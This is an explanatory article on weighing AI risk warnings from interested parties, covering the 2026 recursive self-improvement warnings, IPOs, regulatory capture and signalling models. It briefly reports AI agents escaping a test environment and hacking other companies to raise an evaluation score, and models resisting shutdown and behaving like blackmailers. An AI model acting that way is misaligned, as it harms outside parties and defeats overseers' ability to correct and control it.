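# Judging AI risk warnings when the people issuing them have mixed incentives

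## What a risk warning says and why the speaker's interests matter

A risk warning is a public claim that a technology may cause a stated harm, usually with a call for some action. Many of the most prominent warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from people who build it, sell it, campaign against it or earn their living by studying it. Their warnings are hard to weigh as evidence because these speakers may know more about the danger than anyone else, but may also stand to profit from the public's belief or disbelief in it.

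### The warnings of June 2026

In the first days of June 2026, the AI companies OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) both described recursive self-improvement as a danger. The term means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement. Both companies also took a first step towards selling shares to the public.

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a stock market listing. Three days later, it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro, who leads the company's in-house institute, and Jack Clark, one of its founders. They reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and argued that this trend, taken far enough, ends in a system that can design its own successor. They thought progress was unlikely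 to stall, and that the evidence favoured a future in which AI does most of the work while humans still choose the research directions. They discussed loss of control under a third scenario, full recursive self-improvement, which they called plausible but not inevitable.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development, and said Anthropic expected to do so if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. They acknowledged the obstacles. Several rich laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and somebody would have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos. They wrote that a company could pause alone tomorrow, but that this would mostly change which company was ahead.

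OpenAI is openly working towards something close to what it warns about. Its blueprint for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, called recursive self-improvement potentially "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade", because it puts in doubt whether humans can still understand and steer the technology. The blueprint mainly asked for a government body that would evaluate the most capable models before release but have no power to block them. On June 8, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Built for broad benefit* an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development "when needed". They also listed an automated AI researcher as the first of the company's three goals, and said that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's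 research by March 2028. Their reason was that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is too hard to solve quickly without AI's help.

OpenAI filed for its own listing that same Monday, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). The most recent funding rounds had valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Stan noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) that both companies had also released their most powerful models yet within the same two weeks.

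The proposals were older than the filings, although the timing looked bad and critics said so at once. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a report from the news agency AFP, said OpenAI had called for an international authority with power over the growth of AI capability as early as 2023. The listings therefore cannot explain where the idea came from, though they might explain why both companies brought it up again that week.

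### The parts of a warning

A complete warning has six parts: the hazard, how it would happen, its probability, a date, the conditions ("unless somebody does X") and the action demanded. Few warnings have all six. Favaro and Clark give a typical warning in the central sentence of their essay, where they write that "the rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models could compound" when models build the next generation, becoming more common and harder to understand "until we lose control of them". Misalignment here means that a model pursues its objective in ways that violate what people intended.

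| Part | Question | In Favaro and Clark's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What harm? | Present: people lose control of AI systems |
| Mechanism | By what route? | Present: flaws in one generation of models grow in the next |
| Probability | How likely? | Missing: only "could" |
| Date | By when? | Missing |
| Conditions | If what happens, and unless who does what? | Half present: it applies if models build their successors, with nothing on what would prevent the harm |
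| Action | Who should do what? | Missing here; the proposal to create an option to pause comes later in the essay |

Even the hazard is loosely defined. "Lose control" could mean a company failing to shut down one experiment or humanity no longer being able to shut down any AI system, and anyone judging the sentence in 2035 will need to know which. The mechanism is the best part because it implies that misalignment should become more frequent from one generation of models to the next, which can be measured long before the harm occurs. If misalignment becomes rarer instead, and the tests for it are any good, the warning becomes doubtful.

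The word "could" is compatible with every possible outcome, and the essay's timeline dates the last step "20XX?". People at Anthropic have given numbers elsewhere, but for different claims. In May, Clark put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That gives a probability and a date for the condition but does not cover harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a figure that Nolan (2026) repeated without a date in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. That harm is much worse than some loss of control, and it might arrive by any route. The two figures therefore do not combine into a forecast of losing control in the way the essay describes. Such a forecast would require multiplying Clark's figure by the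 chance of losing control once models do train their successors, and the essay contains no estimate of that chance.

Journalists and analysts tend to fill the gaps in these warnings. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, summarised Favaro and Clark's essay as a warning about a breakthrough "perhaps two years away", though they never gave that date. CNN's story, Isidore's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026), ran under a headline about a call for a "global freeze", but Favaro and Clark had asked for the means to slow down or pause. The Star reported that OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement by March 2028, when Altman and Pachocki had written only of AI doing much of the research "in tandem with our own researchers". Anyone who later judges these warnings from the press coverage will judge them by dates and demands that their authors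 did not write.

### Sincerity, truth and wisdom

People who argue about a warning often fail to separate whether the speaker believes it, whether it is true, and whether the proposed action is wise. The critics of June 2026 mostly addressed different questions from one another. Gary Marcus, an academic known for his attacks on AI hype, questioned the speakers' sincerity when he told AFP that the slowdown talk struck him as "pre-IPO marketing". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, disputed the choice of hazard, saying that "the real danger is not in the future" and pointing to job losses and surveillance now. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, attacked both the motive and the remedy when he accused Anthropic of stoking fear to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors.

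Even if Marcus is entirely right about the marketing, misalignment could still compound from one model to the next. An engineer who sincerely worries about it could also be wrong.

In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued that a leading laboratory that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would bar itself from using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have access, and that Anthropic was doing the reverse. Howard added that he did not want a slowdown and would rather open the process up to as many people as possible. He therefore found Anthropic's conduct at odds with its words and rejected the remedy, but he hardly addressed whether models could slip out of control.

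Others accept the danger but dispute the remedy. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan for an international slowdown to reduce the risk of human extinction. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that in practice it may be better to start with American regulation and expand from there. Favaro and Clark themselves conceded that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". A reader might think Favaro and Clark are honest and right about the danger, and still oppose a badly designed pause.

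The questions are partly related. When a well-informed person sincerely believes something, that is some evidence for it. Whether an action is wise depends partly on whether the danger is real, but also on the action's downsides and how rivals would respond. A precaution with few downsides can make sense even if the disaster is unlikely, and a remedy that does not work is a bad idea even if the danger is real.

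### Why outsiders depend on interested parties

An interested party is anyone who gains or loses money, power, status or legal protection depending on whether others believe a claim. AI companies clearly qualify, as do campaigners whose donations rise with public alarm and investors who call the alarm overblown and would lose money under strict regulation.

A neutral person usually lacks the evidence to assess AI risks, so readers can't simply ignore everyone with mixed incentives. Favaro and Clark pointed out that public tests of AI models cannot measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, so they used Anthropic's internal records. In one exercise, they took 129 moments when the company's researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended,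 judged whether the human or the model had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. They reported in a footnote that the models won only about 20% of the time on 127 other moments when the human had made a strong move. That is a useful check, and they deserve credit for publishing it, but nobody outside the company can pick a different sample of sessions or replace the judge with a human.

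OpenAI's numbers raise the same difficulty. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, a figure that only OpenAI can measure.

Companies also hold the records of what goes wrong. OpenAI itself revealed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Disclosure is often limited. In the table of contents of a risk report Anthropic published, one entry is listed only as "Appendix redacted".

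Governments are not much better placed to judge these warnings. OpenAI conceded in its blueprint that policymakers have "limited visibility" into progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that commented on the blueprint, said that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not exist yet, and neither does a supply of certified assessors to apply them. The companies have asked for such assessors. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports.

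For now, then, the people best informed about AI risks work for the companies developing AI. In late July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day. Of the 1,134 people on it, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI.

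Most of these speakers have mixed incentives, with some reasons to exaggerate a danger and others to play it down or report it accurately. Knowing that a speaker has a stake therefore doesn't tell us which way they will lean. Anthropic's share prospectus, which became public in October, is an example. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, and picked out the warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, came away from the same filing with nearly the opposite impression. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argued that the company mentioned extinction briefly, played the danger down "quite a lot" and made recursive self-improvement its core business plan.

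A company selling shares has a motive to disclose risks, because it is harder to sue over a risk it has told investors about. It also has a motive to keep a calm tone, because people buying shares would prefer a normal business. The sums are large enough for either motive to matter. In November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 and offered about 956 million of them itself, worth about $79 billion before fees.

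### The verdicts a warning can receive

A warning is true if the hazard it described was real, whether or not anyone later prevented the harm. It is a false alarm if later evidence shows that the hazard was absent or far smaller than claimed. A warning is heeded if it led to action meant to prevent the harm, in which case the outcome is no longer a direct test of the warning. Other warnings are not yet decidable because the predicted date has not come, the conditions have not arisen, or nobody has the evidence.

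These verdicts can overlap. A single claim about a hazard cannot be both a true warning and a false alarm, but either can be "heeded", since that word describes what people did about the claim. A heeded claim can also be "not yet decidable", sometimes for good. If people act and no harm follows, a true warning and a false alarm look much the same from outside. This leads to the preparedness paradox, in which people mistakenly believe a danger was never serious because preparation kept the damage small. Telling a true warning from a false alarm then requires an argument about what would have happened if everyone had ignored it.

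Favaro and Clark's sentence could end up under any of these headings. It would be a false alarm if models started building their successors, nobody slowed down, and misalignment faded from one generation to the next. If progress stalls before models can build their successors, the warning will go untested. It can't be decided yet. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in September that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", and that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) is the company's fullest statement of that position. If the laboratories do slow down together and nothing goes wrong, much of the case for or against the warning will rest on the companies' own records of how misalignment had been changing up to that point.

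## Who gains and who loses when AI is called dangerous

The critics of June 2026 mostly pointed to one motive, the coming share sales. Many other motives affect people who dismiss AI risk as well as people who warn about it.

### The parties and their stakes

| Party | Reasons to stress the danger | Reasons to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies that warn | A reputation for candour; recruits who care about safety; perhaps rules that burden rivals | Lawsuits, restrictions, nervous customers |
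| AI companies that do not warn | Few, unless the resulting rules would hurt a rival more | Freedom to release products as they like |
| Investors | Higher share prices, if danger suggests power or rules keep out competitors | Lower share prices, if governments slow or ban the product |
| Employees with shares | Influence over what their company does | Their own wealth and their employer's goodwill |
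| Former employees | Attention; jobs with campaign groups | Future work in the industry; any shares they kept |
| Campaign groups and their funders | Donations, members, access to politicians | Credibility, if the harm does not come |
| Academics and authors | Grants and readers | Industry money; the respect of sceptical colleagues |
| Politicians | Worried voters | Industry donations; fear of losing a race with China |
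| People who publicly dismiss the danger | Few | Investments that regulation would hurt; a following that likes the message |

A company that warns about AI probably benefits mainly through its reputation. The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, called existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something equally permanent) an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic, because naming the danger was part of its brand. The company's reputation for safety also attracts staff, such as Jacob Coxon, who joined because of it in 2026 and resigned that September with a warning about extinction.

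The same warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. California is suing OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders said the case was about "knowingly building" models without safeguards, in a post reproduced in DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Years of published warnings would help a plaintiff prove that a company acted knowingly. Anthropic has also lost government goodwill because of its caution. The US Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the military use of Claude, and a federal court ruled in August 2026 that this was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

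Companies that do not warn have simpler incentives. In late 2024, Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg had invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he worried that lawmakers would see companies like Facebook as a menace. Zuckerberg's motive for dismissing the fears is unusually well documented, though he may well have also believed they were silly.

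Amazon holds preferred stock in Anthropic and marked up the value of that stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to Allmind. If fear made AI companies more valuable, Amazon's leaders would have a reason to spread it. But according to Obsolete, Amazon's chairman, Jeff Bezos, said in December 2023 that AI tools were far more likely to save people than to destroy them, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, did not mention extinction in a 2024 letter to shareholders.

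Some of this money goes into politics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Brockman is therefore helping to pay for campaigns against strict rules while his company warns about recursive self-improvement. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want safeguards.

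Employees with shares have a strong reason to keep quiet. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor story that the company's listing created thousands of millionaires and several billionaires. Some employees speak up anyway. About ten weeks before the sale, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%, a statement that could have hurt the share price. DMNews reported that after Coxon's resignation, David Sacks said the listing "must be paused" until somebody had investigated the claims.

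Campaign groups depend on donors, who may have their own stakes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who became the largest individual funder of AI safety work, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Academics compete over which danger deserves attention. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described critics, many of them in universities, who dismissed the claims of both doomsayers and enthusiasts as "AI hype" and wanted action on bias, misinformation and economic disruption. Scholars who work on those subjects stand to gain grants and readers if governments agree with them, though they may still be right.

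### The sales argument

Many critics say that AI companies profit from fear. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A technology that could wipe out humanity must be extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay for powerful technology.
3. Talk of extinction therefore brings AI companies more money.
4. The companies know this, and warn for that reason.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the case for the first three. Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, reasons that an AI able to end civilisation can surely manage some office email. The fourth step is optional for him. He writes that the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not", and that the risks can be real as well. (He has a small stake of his own, since the article mentions his latest book.)

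Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, coined the related term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. He was mainly criticising academics, journalists and film-makers. For example, someone who warns that a social network can control minds is repeating what the company that runs it tells advertisers. Criti-hype can therefore help a company even when the critic hates it and gets nothing from it.

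The first step is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system isn't necessarily a useful one. Anthropic's prospectus lists attempts by its models to "resist shutdown" and behaviour "resembling blackmail". A manager deciding whether to give Claude access to the company's email is unlikely to find that attractive. Some extinction scenarios also don't require an all-powerful system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the misuse of language models and biological design tools to make weapons.

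Swoboda and colleagues also looked at the third step. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction also grew. They found no evidence that the talk caused the funding. They proposed a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT drew in the money and rapid development then made more people worried. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which would not welcome a finding that talk of extinction increased funding.

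Another reply is that most technology giants avoid calling AI dangerous and have prospered. Obsolete found that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to say explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. The market value of Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips for training large models, grew from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had never worried about the technology. This refutes the idea that the whole industry needs fear to prosper. It is a weaker reply to the charge against Anthropic or OpenAI, because a young company asking for billions has more need to persuade investors that its product will change the world.

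The concern is also older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He became more optimistic as the company grew, and his September 2024 essay did not mention extinction. If fear were the best way to raise money, we would expect his warnings to have grown stronger instead. But the warnings returned in June 2026, just as both companies were preparing to go public, which complicates that trend.

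Public fear of AI can also hurt the companies that build it. Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would name public hostility to AI as a key risk factor, and protesters stood outside the company's headquarters on its first day of trading. Nobody has worked out whether the attention helps companies more than the backlash hurts them. The sales argument is most believable for start-ups seeking investors or staff, but even then its fourth step needs separate evidence about motive.

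### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve the regulated firms, for instance by shutting out rivals. The argument about AI is that large companies issue warnings to create demand for rules that will leave them with fewer competitors. Following rules costs money, and a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more revenue than a start-up can.

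In October 2025, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering an essay in which Jack Clark described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In July 2026, Sacks added that treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft would hurt American developers who build on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). As a venture capitalist, Sacks is an interested party too.

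The classic model of such alliances comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. While reviewing proposed regulations for the government, he noticed that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, his 1983 article, explains this using laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because their legal competitors have to shut. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

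In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI, with earnest advocates of regulation as the Baptists and those who would profit from it as the bootleggers (Fortune, 2023). The model helps explain which rules pass and who benefits from them. It treats the Baptists as sincere and does not imply that alcohol is harmless. A company like Anthropic could be both Baptist and bootlegger, with staff who fear the technology and shareholders who would welcome fewer rivals.

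The companies have a mixed record on AI safety bills. According to Obsolete, Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, the first serious attempt at binding AI safety rules in the US. Their opposition fits better with wanting weak rules, or rules of their own design, than with wanting regulation in general. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. In 2025, it endorsed a milder successor, Senate Bill 53.

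Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the main duties in Senate Bill 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both would bind Anthropic and its largest rivals but exempt nearly every start-up, so neither is a good way to shut out small competitors. Sacks could reply that start-ups build on large open models and would suffer if the rules discouraged developers from releasing them.

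His charge is stronger against some later proposals. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks told the two companies to slow down, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would supersede product liability. An approval process that shields companies from lawsuits would be a clear private benefit. The request for a waiver is harder to interpret. An agreement among competitors to slow down may break antitrust law even if their reasons are honest, so a sincere company would ask for a waiver just as a would-be cartel would.

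### Anthropic's prospectus and share sale

US securities law gives companies a different reason to talk about danger. A company selling shares to the public must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement omits a material fact it should have included, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Because listing a risk that never materialises does a company almost no harm, lawyers tend to list too many.

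The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is nearly twice as long as the 48 pages describing its business, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, spent about 38 pages on risks in a prospectus of similar length.

The sentence about "existential risks to humanity" is worded more cautiously than the headlines. It says that people inside and outside the company have raised the concern that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if developers fail to apply appropriate safeguards. It gives no probability or date, and it does not quite endorse the concern.

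The State of AI argued that the extinction warning in Anthropic's prospectus deserves more weight than earlier warnings because the company made it under legal liability. This is partly right, since a false statement could be expensive. But the liability mostly punishes companies for saying too little, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic's managers think extinction is likely. The law does not fully explain the warning either, because Reuters found that few companies, if any, had warned investors of possible human extinction. Anthropic probably had less choice than most, because its leaders had discussed the subject in public for years and leaving it out would have looked like concealment.

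Investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering on record. The price of $83 a share was above the range the company had proposed and valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows.

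The sale does not show whether the warning helped, as the sales argument would suggest, because nobody can observe what the same company would have fetched without it. Stan reported other reasons to buy: revenue had reached $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025, and Altman said that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply. There were also reasons for a lower price, including a loss of $104 billion in nine months, much of it from a one-off charge. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might discount the stock because the company must balance their interests against humanity's. Investors had also known about Anthropic's fears for years, so they learned little new from the prospectus.

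The sale also does not show that buyers thought the warning was false. Cash and other companies' shares would be just as worthless after human extinction, so a buyer who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has no reason to prefer them on that account.

### Whether experts' beliefs follow their interests

If interest determined belief, people who earn their living from AI safety should be the most worried, people in industry the least, and academics somewhere in between. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, allows a rough comparison. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average scores:

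| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first row fits the prediction, but the second and third do not. People in industry were less dismissive than academics about shutting AI down, and less likely than even safety researchers to call safety work a waste of time. The large gap is between safety researchers and everyone else.

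These numbers are weak evidence. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of 1/7 and the industry averages are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests that only about 7 safety researchers and 14 industry people answered. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship. The industry group also doesn't separate companies that warn from companies that don't.

The same gap could appear without any bias from money, because people who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in safety. Differences in knowledge might also contribute. Field found that the least worried respondents were the least familiar with safety concepts, and that the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

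A much larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question put to the audience before an event at Harvard. The wording and timing differed, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap, because people who come to hear about AI risk tend to be worried about it already, whether or not anyone pays them.

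Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values, so evidence could settle some of the dispute. This does not rule out the influence of interests, because the study covered only what the guests said, and a stake in the answer can make one forecast seem more plausible than another.

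## How much an interested speaker's word counts as evidence

A speaker's stake does not settle whether a warning is right, so it is more useful to ask how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not.

### Updating on a warning

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two answers. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

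posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

The prior odds are the listener's odds before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a listener starts out thinking that some danger has a 5% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 19. The effect of a warning then depends on who gives it:

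| Speaker | Chance of warning if real | Chance of warning if not | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns readily | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Warns carefully | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 27% |
| Warns regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 5% |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured them for an AI company. The careful speaker misses more real dangers than the ready one, but the careful speaker's warning is much stronger evidence because it is so rarely a false alarm. The last speaker's warning doesn't change any listener's belief. Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal "neutral" in *Good News and Bad News*.

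A motive to exaggerate makes a speaker more likely to warn of a danger that doesn't exist. This lowers the warning's likelihood ratio towards 1, so the warning is weaker evidence. The ratio does not normally fall below 1, so the warning is not normally a reason to think the danger less likely than before.

The ratio falls below 1, however, if a speaker is more likely to warn when the danger is absent. For example, a company whose latest model is disappointing might warn that its next one will be dangerously powerful, while a company with a dangerous model might keep quiet for fear of regulators. If the chance of a warning is 0.3 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it isn't, hearing one should lower the listener's estimate of the danger's probability from 5% to under 3%.

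Silence can also be informative. The speaker who warns readily stays quiet 10% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it is not. Their silence therefore lowers the listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 5% to about 1.3%, and is stronger evidence than their warning would have been.

A weak warning can work the same way. If someone badly wants to alarm the public and offers only one thin anecdote, they probably have nothing better. Harbaugh and To (2005) found a similar effect in a model of people reporting good news about themselves. Among those who have the news, the least impressive are the most eager to report it, so reporting it can look bad. They tested the idea on academics' use of "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings.

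Learning late that a speaker had a motive to warn is a reason to discount the warning, though it can feel like evidence against the danger. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the danger from 5% to 27% because they think the speaker is careful. If they then discover that the speaker warns readily, they should lower it to 7%. That drop only corrects their overreaction to the warning, and the estimate is still above the original 5%.

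### Fair discounts and the genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin. One example is the argument that AI companies profit from fear, so AI is safe. If Gary Marcus was right that the slowdown talk of June 2026 was marketing before a share sale, readers should have given the companies' word very little weight that week. But a reader who put the chance of losing control of AI at 5% on May 31 had no reason to lower it to 1% after hearing the marketing.

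A speaker's bias is a reason to discount claims that rest on the speaker's word. Jack Clark's forecast about AI models training their successors rests mostly on trust in his judgement, so his stake in Anthropic matters. He and Marina Favaro also argue that flaws in one generation of models could grow in the next. Anyone can examine the premises of that argument, and its strength doesn't depend on who made it.

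A lot of published evidence combines parts readers can assess for themselves with parts they have to trust. Readers of Favaro and Clark's comparison between Claude and Anthropic's researchers can judge whether the result supports a conclusion about AI replacing researchers, but they have to trust the account of the sessions and the grading. It makes sense to discount only the parts that need trust.

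A stake is also a good reason to check an argument more carefully, since an author who wants a particular conclusion may not have looked hard for objections. But to refute the argument, the reader has to find a missed objection, not just suspect that there is one.

### Cheap talk

Many warnings are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them and the listener cannot check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk from a biased speaker can carry some information, and that conflict between the speaker's and listener's interests limits how much.

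The simplest version of their model works like this, with AI regulation as the example:

1. The true level of danger is a number between 0 (none) and 1 (extreme), with every level equally likely. An expert sees the exact number and the government does not.
2. The expert sends a message, which is free to send and impossible to check.
3. The government chooses how strict to be, on the same scale. It wants strictness to equal the danger, and its loss is the square of the gap.
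4. The expert wants strictness to equal the danger plus some amount b, the expert's bias. Both sides know b.

A biased expert would not stay completely honest for long. If the government believed every number, an expert with a bias of 0.05 who saw a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45. Once the government learned to subtract 0.05, the expert would report 0.50, and so on until the exact numbers meant nothing.

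Broad categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" can remain credible, because moving up a whole category may overshoot what the expert wants. Suppose the government responds to each category with the strictness at its midpoint. An expert who sees a danger on the boundary between two categories must like both responses equally, since otherwise experts near the boundary would switch categories. Call the boundary t, the width of the category below it L and the width of the one above it U. The two responses are t − L/2 and t + U/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (U − L)/4. This must equal the expert's ideal response, t + b, so U − L = 4b, which means each category is 4b wider than the one below it.

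If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. So w is positive only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. The largest N that meets this condition is the maximum number of distinct messages the expert can convey.

For b = 0.05, three categories are allowed (0.6) but four are not (1.2). The cut points are at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the government responds with a strictness of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An expert who sees a danger of 0.5 sends the same message as one who sees 0.99. The most alarming message is the least precise, since it covers more than half of the scale.

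Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work through the case of b = 0.1, where the expert can send only two messages, with a cut at 0.3. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give a formula for the listener's average squared error, and its square root is a rough measure of how far off the government's response will typically be:

| Bias (b) | Most messages possible | Cut points | Typical error |
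|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

At b = 0.25, two categories give exactly 1, but the value must be below 1, so the expert can't convey any information and the government does no better than if it had never asked.

The results are reversed for a speaker who wants less regulation than the danger calls for, such as an investor in AI companies, so the most reassuring message is the vaguest. If the investor has a bias of 0.05 in that direction and tells a government "There is nothing to worry about," the danger could be anywhere from 0 to 0.53.

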